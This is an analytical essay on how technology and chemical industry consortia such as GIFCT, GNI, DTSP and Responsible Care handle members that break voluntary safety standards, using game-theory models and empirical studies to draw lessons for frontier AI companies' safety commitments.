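# How technology industry consortia deal with members who break shared safety standards, and what this predicts for frontier AI commitments

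## The three consortia and what defection means

Competing technology companies sometimes agree on safety standards that no law requires, and set up an organisation to manage the agreement. Such an organisation is a consortium if companies pay for all or most of it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) works on terrorist and violent extremist material on online platforms. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) works on free expression and privacy, especially how companies respond when governments want them to take down posts or hand over user data. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP) covers all handling of harmful content and conduct, which the industry calls trust and safety.

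Companies join the three consortia by choice and can leave the same way, which makes it hard to say what should happen when a member stops doing what it agreed to do. The answer also depends on who sits on the board and what a member would lose by leaving, and the consortia differ considerably on both.

### GIFCT

GIFCT's mission is to prevent terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting digital platforms. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched it in 2017 and for some years ran it through an executive committee. *About Our Leadership*, a GIFCT page from that period, describes it as building on the work of the EU Internet Forum, where the European Commission brings platforms and member state governments together to address terrorist content. GIFCT became an independent organisation in 2020.

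The founders have funded GIFCT from the start, and other members began contributing in 2021 (GIFCT, 2022). Dues became compulsory only in 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. That year GIFCT received $3.76 million in contributions and spent $3.24 million, including about $216,000 on incident response and the shared database combined. These sums are tiny next to the founders' revenues. The published breakdown has no separate line for inspecting members, but GIFCT does run a free Membership Advisory Program that helps applicants meet the entry criteria and helps members keep meeting them.

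Companies hold every seat on GIFCT's board. The *Governance* page lists Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube as the founding companies with seats, plus up to two members that the wider membership elects each year (Discord and Twitch for 2026). An Independent Advisory Committee, made up mostly of civil society members, with the rest from governments and intergovernmental bodies, advises the board. In November 2026, GIFCT (2026) reported that it was adding one more elected seat and moving its outside advisers to a looser, "expertise-driven" arrangement, but neither change gives anyone outside the industry a vote.

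GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025 and 44 by November 2026. TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic all joined in 2025. The most concrete benefit of membership is the database. Members also get research from an academic network at King's College London, a private portal and a system for coordinating when an attack has an online side. GIFCT activated that system 14 times in 2025. In its annual report, GIFCT tells prospective members that joining improves a company's credibility with policymakers, users and civil society.

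### How hash sharing works

A hash is a digital fingerprint, a number that software computes from a file and that nobody can use to rebuild the file. GIFCT's hash-sharing database stores hashes of known terrorist and violent extremist content, such as the video that an attacker livestreamed while attacking a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. The images and videos themselves stay with the companies that found them.

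1. A member company, call it Platform A, finds a copy on its service and identifies it as terrorist content.
2. Platform A computes a hash of the video. If the video fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the agreed list of what the database may cover, the hash goes in, with a label for the Buffalo attack. No user data go with it.
3. Someone uploads the same video to Platform B, another member. Platform B's software hashes the upload and looks for that hash in the database.
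4. The software finds a match and flags the video for human review.
5. A reviewer at Platform B confirms the match and applies Platform B's own rules.

Platform B has no duty to remove the video. GIFCT says that a new hash triggers no "direct or automatic action" on another member's service and that each company decides independently what to do about a match. This is reasonable because the same footage may appear in a news report or a researcher's archive, and because members define terrorism slightly differently. But it means outsiders can't easily tell a considered decision to leave a video up from indifference.

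Members also do not have to connect to the database. The entry criteria include a desire to explore technical solutions, which a company can show by expressing interest. The 2025 report lists 23 services, several of which share owners, as connected or connecting. TikTok, Snap and Anthropic are not on that list.

Even so, the database is large. At the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct items. That is about six hashes per item, presumably because edited and re-encoded copies of a video produce different hashes. The Buffalo label alone accounts for 46,280. A small platform could hardly assemble such a collection by itself, and only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement may use it. This makes the database an excludable benefit, meaning something valuable that a consortium can withhold.

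### GNI

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has convened companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), investors and academics since 2008. Its *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, provides for a board of up to six company representatives, three from NGOs, two academics, one investor and an independent chair, so companies hold at most six of the thirteen seats. GNI's outside experts vote as board members on whether a company is living up to its commitments, whereas GIFCT's advise the board without sitting on it.

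A company that joins GNI takes on more than it would at GIFCT. It adopts GNI's principles on free expression and privacy, builds internal procedures to carry them out, lets an independent assessor examine the result and pays annual dues. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Join GNI* page, dues rise with revenue, and a hesitant company can first spend a year as an observer for 30 per cent of the full fee. Observers take part in policy and learning work but not in the accountability process. *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (Legorreta, 2026) reports that AppLogic Networks, the successor to the network technology company Sandvine, started as an observer and became a full member in November 2026. GNI must also, under its charter, seek support from foundations and governments.

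GNI had 125 members by the end of 2025, 19 of them new that year, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026). The total covers all four membership groups, including individual academics, so it is a poor basis for comparing GNI's size with that of GIFCT, which has 44 companies.

The benefits a company gets in return are harder to price. GNI lobbies for its members' common position on surveillance, encryption and content laws, and in 2025 it coordinated responses to network disruptions that states had ordered in Gaza, Iran, Nepal and Tanzania. A telecoms operator ordered to shut down its network probably prefers not to object alone. Membership also offers some help with legal compliance. Anjum (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, describes how Google added the requirements of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to risk processes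 that GNI's principles had already shaped. That is GNI's own account of its usefulness, and a company could build such processes without joining. Only GNI, however, can grant membership in good standing, which it may announce publicly.

### DTSP

Nine companies launched DTSP in February 2021: Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Discord, Pinterest, Reddit, Shopify and Vimeo. Axios' *Tech giants list principles for handling harmful content* (2021) reported that US lawmakers were considering changes to the rules on platforms' liability for content, and that the companies wanted to win back public trust. LinkedIn and Patreon had joined by that August, according to Humanity in Action's *The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership announces David Sullivan*.

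DTSP's members are all companies. It has consulted civil society groups and hired an employee to deal with them, but Morar (2022), in *Tech Firms Take First Step Toward Self-Regulation on Trust & Safety*, still described it as "of course beholden to its members". All members make the same five commitments, on product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency, but each company decides how to carry them out. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership's *DTSP Best Practices* defends this by pointing to the diversity of digital services, and a shop-hosting company and a chat service do need different moderation. But this freedom also makes it hard to show that a company has fallen short. When ten companies assessed themselves in 2022, the published synthesis gave readers little idea of how any single one had done.

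DTSP members get a place to compare notes, a say in the framework and something to show to legislators, but they do not get exclusive use of the framework. In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published it as an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389. The standard, *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), consists of recommendations and is free to download. DTSP has since promoted it well beyond its own membership, for instance at a February 2026 webinar for web hosts and domain registrars with topDNS, an initiative of the internet industry association eco. Tews (2026), in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, argues that companies and governments need a common standard so that they can speak the same language. Free access helps with that but weakens enforcement, because a company expelled from DTSP could keep using the framework.

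### Four ways to defect

Defection means failing to meet a standard that one has accepted. It takes four forms, which call for different responses.

- Open breach: a GIFCT member deletes the ban on terrorist content from its published rules, although membership requires one.
- Quiet neglect: a member keeps the ban on its website and lays off most of the people who review reports of violations.
- Weakening the standard: the members of a consortium turn a duty to publish takedown figures into a duty to consider publishing them.
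- Exit: X, which helped to found GIFCT as Twitter, ended its membership in 2025.

Anyone with a browser can spot an open breach of this sort. Neglect is harder to identify, because outsiders never see the staffing plans and review queues that would show it, and because a consortium that leaves methods to its members has no agreed level of effort to hold them to. GNI's charter partly addresses this by listing kinds of neglect that can be counted: unpaid dues, missed reports, and more than twelve months' absence from meetings and activities. A company could avoid all of these and still neglect its users' privacy, so the charter also lists failure to meet compliance and evaluation requirements.

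Companies that weaken a standard break no rule, because the rule changes along with their conduct. Whether they can do this depends on who sits on the board. At GNI, amending a core document requires support from two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each of the four groups, so companies cannot loosen the principles by themselves. Only companies sit on GIFCT's board, so restraint has to come from outside it, perhaps from advisers or governments that would object.

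Whether exit belongs on the list is debatable. A company that leaves may go on moderating as before, and according to GIFCT's annual report, X left to focus on its internal trust and safety work. But the departing company withdraws from a promise that others relied on, and the consortium no longer has the right to ask whether it is following the standard. A consortium can threaten to expel its members, but they can also choose to leave.

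Misuse of a shared tool is a separate offence from defection. A GIFCT member with excellent moderation could still damage the hash database that other companies depend on, by uploading hashes of lawful protest footage or passing hashes to an outsider. Conversely, a platform that lets extremist accounts flourish may handle the database impeccably. GIFCT has a code of conduct specifically for the database, apart from its membership criteria, and GNI's charter likewise treats disclosing confidential information as a ground for removal distinct from non-compliance.

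Strict rules for a shared tool are not evidence that a consortium enforces its safety standard. Members have a direct interest in stopping misuse of the tool, because a bad hash leads their own reviewers to check the wrong videos. Even so, at the end of 2025 only about 2 per cent of the hashes in the database carried any feedback, nearly all of it agreeing with the original label. A member that neglects the safety standard mostly harms the public and the consortium's reputation, and its competitors may feel little of that harm.

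Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are in much the same position as the consortium members. They have made voluntary safety promises while competing with one another, and each bears the burden of its own caution. Google, Meta and Microsoft have taken part in all three consortia and also build large AI models. The closest parallel is with quiet neglect, which is probably harder to detect in AI. A journalist or a rival can find a terrorist video that a platform fails to remove, but if an AI company skips a safety test before releasing a model, there may be no evidence of it outside the company.

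## Why a company keeps, breaks or leaves a voluntary standard

A member that dislikes a penalty can resign, so the most a consortium can take from a company is whatever the company gets from being a member. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, also concluded that trade associations can penalise a company only with its consent, because nobody can force it into a voluntary programme and it can avoid punishment by leaving.

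### The value of membership as a ceiling

Suppose that following a standard costs a company 10 a year in staff, audits and forgone revenue, and that membership brings it benefits worth 15. If it complies, it ends the year 5 ahead. If it cheats, it saves the 10 and keeps the 15, unless the consortium catches it and withholds that year's benefits, which leaves it with nothing. Call the chance of that p. Cheating is then worth 15 × (1 − p) on average, and complying is at least as good when

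15 − 10 ≥ 15 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 10/15.

The consortium has to punish cheating at least two-thirds of the time. In general, the minimum rate is the cost of compliance divided by the value of membership.

If membership is worth only 6, that ratio is above 1. Complying loses the company 4 a year and leaving costs it nothing, so no rule or voting procedure can make complying better than leaving. The company leaves or, if checks are lax, stays and cheats until someone catches it.

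Only benefits that a company would lose by leaving count towards the 15. These include GIFCT's hash-sharing database but not DTSP's free framework. A better reputation for the whole industry mostly doesn't count either, though it can be worth a lot. When a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, investors marked down other chemical companies too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this kind of spillover from accidents in the US chemical industry shrank after the industry set up a shared safety programme. But a chemical company can stay outside such a programme and free-ride on the industry's better reputation. For this reason, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs, whose brand has to benefit their own members enough to offset the costs of joining and complying. Sponsors that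 can't offer much can expect few members. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, predicted low participation in all but the most trivial voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because politics limits the inducements it can offer.

The ceiling also differs from member to member. Unlike a small platform, Google or Meta could probably build a tolerable substitute for GIFCT's database. If so, a consortium has the least hold over its largest members, and it would lose the most money and coverage if they left. Outsiders can raise the ceiling. For example, a regulator could inspect companies more often after they leave, or customers could drop them. A deposit that a company forfeits if it breaks the rules would also raise the ceiling, but the company has to agree to pay one.

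### What repetition adds

Competitors also watch one another, and can respond to one company's cheating by cheating themselves. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. Suppose each company earns 6 a round when all comply and 2 when all defect. A company that defects alone earns 10, because it avoids the cost of compliance but still benefits from the public trust that the others' compliance creates. A company that complies alone earns less than 2, so when all are defecting, none gains by being the only one to comply. Every company earns more when all comply than when all defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting.

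Now let all the companies follow a simple rule: comply until somebody defects, then defect for good. A company tempted to cheat compares 6 in every round with 10 now and 2 in every round after that. The comparison turns on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. At δ = 0.9 the company treats a dollar next round as 90 cents now. Adding up all future rounds, complying is at least as good when

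6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, 4. The denominator is that gain plus the 4 that the company loses in each later round, when it earns 2 instead of 6. If a company that defects alone earns 20, the threshold rises to (20 − 6)/(20 − 2), or about 0.78.

These figures assume that rivals notice a breach at once. A company that quietly neglects the standard can go unnoticed for several rounds and collect the high payoff in each, so cooperation lasts only if companies give more weight to future payoffs.

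| Rounds before rivals respond | Threshold if defecting alone pays 10 | Threshold if it pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The discount factor, δ, also includes the chance that there is no next round. A company that discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91 if it is sure the contest will continue. If a company gets 20 by being the only one to defect, a chance of roughly one in seven that the contest ends this year is enough to lower δ below 0.78 and end cooperation.

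When one round may decide the whole contest, as in some models of AI races, the prize for being the only defector also grows. At a prize of 100, the threshold is about 0.96, which this company cannot reach even if it expects to compete forever. And if the winner has no rivals left, nobody can punish it. If everyone knows which round is the last, they will all defect in it. That removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

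Even patient companies may fail to cooperate, because no company gains by complying alone when all the others defect. Universal defection is therefore stable at any discount factor. The companies also punish a single cheat by abandoning the standard, which hurts all of them and the public. A consortium can do better by directing the penalty at the offender.

A consortium that expels cheats permanently can deter cheating with weaker checking. In the earlier example, the company pays 10 to comply and gets 15 from membership. If it keeps the benefits for the year in which it cheats but loses them for good once caught, the consortium needs to catch cheating only about 22 per cent of the time at a discount factor of 0.9, because the company stands to lose many years of membership. At a discount factor of 0.5, even certain detection would not deter it.

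### Joining for cover

Enforcement also affects who applies. Outsiders usually can't tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, so they treat membership of a respected programme as evidence of care. That evidence is worth most to the companies most likely to face a lawsuit, an inspection or a protest. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer disproportionately attracts the people who are most expensive to serve, as when those who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a shared standard without penalties as a potential "smoke screen" behind which companies look alike. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted industry practice. A company that feels protected by this argument may also take less care than it did before joining, which is known as moral hazard.

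A consortium needs membership to be valuable, or it has nothing to threaten members with. But if it doesn't check compliance, valuable membership also attracts poor performers, who collect the 15 without paying the 10. Their presence makes membership worth less to the companies that meet the standard. Lenox suggests that some clean companies stay out because joining could damage their reputation.

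### Starting with small penalties

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, suggests that a consortium should not expel a member for a first offence. The arrangements that lasted typically used graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. Ostrom reasoned that someone who breaks a rule by mistake or in a bad year may otherwise be a dependable member, and that a heavy fine breeds resentment. A small fine reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones complying.

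A consortium also has reason to start with small penalties because it loses its leverage over a company it expels. The company no longer has to report to it and has no membership benefits left to lose. Other members may find it easier to vote for a warning than to expel a competitor or partner.

If a first breach brings only a private notice, a company can cheat until the notice arrives and then stop. Graduated sanctions therefore depend on frequent checks and a real prospect of the later penalties. Farmers who share an irrigation canal see each other's fields every day, but a consortium can't watch its members that closely. The harm differs too. Overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, whereas King and Lenox point out that a chemical company's pollution hurts fellow members of its trade association only through the industry's reputation. The association can protect its members by improving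 public opinion without reducing the pollution.

### Responsible Care without penalties

Responsible Care, the programme that followed the Bhopal disaster, is probably the best-studied test of these ideas. The main US chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched it in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels, so a company could in principle satisfy the pollution-prevention code by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could revoke a membership but had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

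King and Lenox compared members with other US chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that manufacturing plants have to report to the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. They also allowed for how well known each company was, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

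Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Membership correlated more strongly with being in a dirty line of business (0.27) than with being dirty by the standards of the company's own line (0.08). Large and well-known companies also joined more often, so companies did not join only for cover.

Membership did not appear to speed up improvement. On the relative measure, members improved more slowly than non-members each year, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in annual change. The gap was statistically significant at first, but not when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. This second method is better at removing hidden differences between companies, but its estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that members did worse is therefore weak, and the failure to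 find that they did better is more convincing.

The pattern was similar for total emissions. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. This may be because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that may have had nothing to do with membership.

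The study has weaknesses. It measured plant size by number of employees, and some of those numbers were estimated from production figures. Members may have reported emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic emissions are also only part of what the codes cover. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, notes that interviews at 16 companies found the clearest changes in dealings with local communities and in checks on distributors.

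In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the production figures in particular, because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80. They also addressed the problem that companies choose whether to join. They predicted membership from conditions at a company's other plants, then used that prediction to estimate how membership affected a plant's emissions. For example, Dow might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, and that pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana.

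An analysis of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, using employee numbers as a proxy for output. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to output by 7 to 9 per cent. A later analysis by the same researchers, with a larger sample, put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent, equivalent to about four years of the industry's average progress. The estimated harm depends on the sample and method, but neither analysis shows an average benefit.

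Accidents are an exception. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). Li, Khanna and Vidovic list the result among findings that self-regulation improved members' performance, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff. Preventing one offsets part of the cost of compliance, so even a weak programme can be enough to persuade a company to comply.

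### Adding outside certification

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to such findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to be certified by a third party. If poor checking had been the main problem, members' results should have improved after that.

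*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies and found no statistically significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Neither result proves that certification did nothing, since an average can hide gains at some plants, and serious accidents are too rare to give precise estimates.

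Still, two explanations seem plausible. One is that certifiers looked at the wrong thing. According to Nash, reviewers in the optional reviews before 2005 checked that a company had a documented plan for, say, a chemical spill in transit, but not whether the plan worked. The other is that certification only evaluates companies, and detection without a penalty changes little. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes need both impartial evaluation and a way to discipline members, through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation.

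The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 plants and a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall Responsible Care caused.

### Four trade associations compared

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies tended to join another. By Lenox's account, the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful programmes had no such history. This fits the theory, but Lenox gives only the direction of the differences, not their size, and presents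 the link to expulsion as speculation. The programmes were also in different industries and differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of expulsion.

Nash's separate account of the programmes in these industries helps explain why some associations punish members and others don't. In 1996, Responsible Care's board began giving the names of lagging members to one of its committees, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, though the association maintained that it had expelled nobody.

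The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members resell manufacturers' chemicals, was much tougher. It adopted its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline, in July 1992. All of them later complied and rejoined. It terminated three memberships in 1995 because the companies would not submit their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after a 1998 vote to require on-site audits. A company whose audit found deficiencies had a year to correct them and had to pay for a second audit.

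The distributors could be strict because their suppliers cared how they handled chemicals. Responsible Care obliged chemical manufacturers to check the companies that handled their products, and a handful of the 16 manufacturers in the interview study had dropped distributors that fell short. A distributor that left its association still faced these checks, and it lost a common audit that could spare it a separate inspection by every supplier. Membership therefore had value beyond public relations, and the members themselves pressed for the stricter rules. Even so, the 12 terminations that Nash describes were for refusing a review, not for what a reviewer found.

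## Defining a breach and checking for it

A consortium can punish only breaches it has defined and found. In the earlier example, complying was better than cheating only if the consortium punished at least two-thirds of cheats. Outsiders can't observe that rate at GIFCT, GNI or DTSP, but they can look at how precise each standard is, who checks compliance, what the checkers are allowed to see and what they have found. GNI checks its members much more thoroughly than the other two, and its board has found no company in breach in four completed rounds of assessment.

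### GNI's good-faith test

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) supplements its principles with implementation guidelines on how a company should treat a government's demand for user data or for a takedown. The company should prefer written demands, interpret them narrowly, keep records and object when a demand looks overbroad or unlawful. *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), the public report on the fourth round of company assessments, quotes the guidelines as calling it "neither practical nor desirable" to challenge every such demand. The guidelines leave a company much discretion over which demands to challenge, and it may consider severity, cost and likelihood of success, among other things. So a company that hands a dissident's messages to the police without objecting has not necessarily breached the principles.

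Under the Global Network Initiative's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework*, the board also judges the company as a whole, weighing its full record over a set period and allowing for differences in size, business model and markets. To pass, a company must be trying in good faith to carry out the principles and must show "improvement over time". A compliance problem in the assessor's final report does not by itself mean that the company fails, but the company must draw up a corrective action plan with a timeline and a way of measuring the result.

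"Improvement over time" measures a company against its own past. This is fair to a telecoms operator that starts with almost no procedures and builds them, and in principle it could detect a company that lets good procedures decay. But two companies with the same finding may treat their users very differently. The test is also weaker for new members. BT and Ericsson both received the full favourable finding, including on improvement, at their first independent assessment, when GNI presumably had little to compare them with except what they had reported about themselves.

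GNI argues that a rating would be "definitive but fleeting", because new products create new risks and new laws change what governments can demand. Its members also differ widely. Network equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson don't normally receive government demands, so a detailed rule on answering such demands would miss most of what matters in their business. These are good reasons for a flexible standard, but weaker reasons for having no fixed minimum, such as a log of every demand that the company may lawfully record.

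### Assessors whom companies choose and pay

GNI accredits and trains the outside assessors. Six organisations carried out assessments in the fourth round, including Deloitte, the certification company DNV and the law firm Foley Hoag. Each member company picks an accredited assessor and negotiates the price and timetable with it. An assessor that hopes for repeat business therefore has some reason to be lenient.

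The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* says assessors may charge only customary fees, must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and must wait 12 months after an assessment before taking a job with the company or doing other GNI-related work for it. The 12-month bar does little to prevent repeat business, because assessments are supposed to be two to three years apart and the same team can return for the next one.

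The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) also lets the company decide whether it or the assessor writes the first draft of most of the report. The assessor must verify whatever the company drafts, remains responsible for the content, and must write some parts alone, including the recommendations and the comments on individual cases. Having the company write the first draft saves money, and the company knows its own systems best. But the company then decides what to mention, and it is easier for the assessor to verify a statement than to notice an omission.

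Much of the report is a process review, a long questionnaire about the company's systems and policies. One question is whether the company has a senior-directed human rights function, which is answered with a yes or no and a description of about 50 words. For another, the company has about 50 words to explain how its board oversees its work on the principles. An assessor can confirm answers like these with an organisation chart and a few interviews. Later assessments of the same company can reuse any wording that is still accurate.

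The rest consists of case studies, usually eight, which show whether the procedures operate in practice. GNI's NGOs, academics and investors suggest cases. This is probably the best feature of the design, since a local NGO may know about a shutdown that the company would rather not discuss. In the fourth round, 68 of the 88 cases were chosen in response to their suggestions. The company and the assessor decide the final list, but the assessor must explain any omitted suggestions.

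The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) reports that assessors for that round reviewed thousands of pages and held 114 interviews, about ten per company. But eight cases can't show how a company usually behaves when it may receive thousands of government requests in the same period. If it mishandled one request in 20, a random sample of eight would contain no mishandled requests about 66 per cent of the time (0.95 to the eighth power). GNI's sample is deliberately not random. Choosing difficult cases makes assessors more likely to find a problem, but nobody can then estimate how often the company mishandles requests. GNI acknowledges this limit and says that the assessment does not judge how a company handled any individual case.

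### What reaches the board and the public

An interior ministry might phone a telecoms operator and tell it to cut off mobile data in one province, and the operator might obey without asking for a written order. Under the toolkit, information about this would have to pass through several stages.

1. Somebody has to propose the case. If no NGO in GNI has heard of the shutdown, this is up to the assessor or the operator.
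2. The assessor asks for the documents. The operator may withhold some of them because the law forbids disclosure, because they contain privileged legal advice, or for competitive reasons. It has to describe what it is withholding as specifically as is practicable.
3. The operator reviews the draft report twice. It can correct errors, suggest revisions and take out confidential material, in some cases even the name of the country. The assessor may include non-public information only with the operator's express permission.
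4. GNI members question the assessor at a review meeting. The assessor may not disclose non-public information beyond what is in the report, and the members may not try to obtain any.
5. GNI reports to the public. The operator can keep any non-public information out of GNI's account.

The operator's conduct could be left out at any of these stages without anyone lying. Readers outside GNI see the least, because GNI combines cases in its public reports and leaves most of them anonymous. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024) introduces summaries of only a sample of the 88 cases.

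There are sound reasons for much of this secrecy. US law can forbid a company to reveal that it has received a national security letter, a type of secret demand for data. A government that learned how a company resists its orders could write orders that are harder to resist. GNI's board also includes people from rival companies, so a law firm checks each assessment report for antitrust problems before the board sees it. Peer review by competitors therefore gives a company another reason to withhold evidence.

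Assessors must also state whether they had enough information, and in the fourth round all of them said they did. When they could not obtain a document, they interviewed senior managers, sent the company written questions or read files on an employee's screen. The companies therefore seem to have cooperated, but this is weaker evidence that they hid nothing, because assessors can't report that a document is missing if they don't know it exists.

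### Thirty favourable findings

The first round of assessments covered GNI's three founding companies, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The Centre for Internet and Society's *GNI Assessment Finds ICT Companies Protect User Privacy and Freedom of Expression* records that all three were in compliance. Access Now, a digital rights group, praised the exercise as a step forward in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. The second round added Facebook and LinkedIn, and the board judged all five compliant (Global Network Initiative, 2016). Telecoms operators and an equipment maker joined for the third, in which assessors held 125 interviews and examined 86 cases. The Global Network Initiative (2020) announced that all 11 companies had passed, and all 11 passed again in the fourth round.

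| Round | Companies assessed | Assessed for the first time | Favourable findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015/16 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2018/19 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021/22 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 14 | 30 |

How surprising a run of 30 favourable findings is depends on how common adverse findings are. If every assessment independently had the same chance, q, of an adverse finding, the chance of 30 favourable findings in a row would be (1 − q)³⁰. That is about 4 per cent if q is 10 per cent, but about 21 per cent if q is 5 per cent, which is not remarkable.

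But the results are not independent. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo have each passed four times and Facebook, now Meta, three times, so four companies account for half of the findings. A company that sets up a human rights team for one assessment will usually still have it at the next, so its second pass adds less evidence than its first. Counting each of the 14 companies once is the most cautious approach.

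| Chance of an adverse finding | Chance of a clean record, 30 independent results | Chance of a clean record, 14 independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 49% |
| 10% | 4% | 23% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 4% |

The right figure probably lies between the two columns, though even 14 may be too high, because the same board applied the same test to everyone. A company that leaves before its next assessment also never shows up as a failure. Millicom and Telefónica were in the third round but not the fourth, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with their conduct.

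More fundamentally, q is the chance that the board *finds* a company in breach, which is the chance that the company has fallen short multiplied by the chance that the board notices and says so. If one company in five fell short and the board caught a quarter of them, q would be 5 per cent. A clean record would then be quite likely, and a company that meant to cheat would have little to fear. But q would also be 5 per cent if only one company in 20 fell short and the board caught every one. The clean record is therefore about equally consistent with conscientious companies and with a weak check.

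GNI could learn more by asking a second assessor, chosen and paid by GNI itself, to repeat a few assessments. If the second assessor kept finding problems that the first had missed, the favourable findings would be much less credible.

### What changed in the fifth round

The fifth round began in 2024 and is not finished. Six companies completed their assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. GNI published its account of these assessments in November 2026.

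These assessments did find weaknesses, according to Anjum. Zoom was advised to set up a dedicated, senior-directed human rights function. The toolkit includes a yes-or-no question about this function, and all 11 companies in the previous round had one. MTN, an African telecoms group, was advised to simplify its human rights playbook so that local staff could use it without special training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which relies on volunteers to govern its projects, needed standard written procedures for responding to government demands in different countries. Some of these findings concern fairly basic elements of the standard, but GNI's account presents them as recommendations for improvement. The clean record in earlier rounds may therefore be partly due to how GNI classifies faults rather than a failure to notice them.

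In earlier rounds, GNI's board reviewed the evidence alone. Now a task force reads the assessor's report, meets with the company and makes a first determination, and the board makes the final one. The task force is drawn from the Accountability Committee, which any GNI member can join if it meets the participation, confidentiality and training requirements. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, explains that membership had grown much faster than the board and that GNI wanted to draw on the extra expertise. Having more reviewers should lead to more awkward questions for companies, although the limits on what reviewers may ask have not changed.

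Companies can now also present a difficult case to the committee before their assessment, in what GNI calls a tabletop exercise. Members discuss a recent problem, and the company gets advice while it can still use it. If the company later counts the exercise as one of its eight cases, the assessor has to check that the original presentation was accurate and complete. A committee that has advised a company on a case may find it harder to criticise the company for following the advice.

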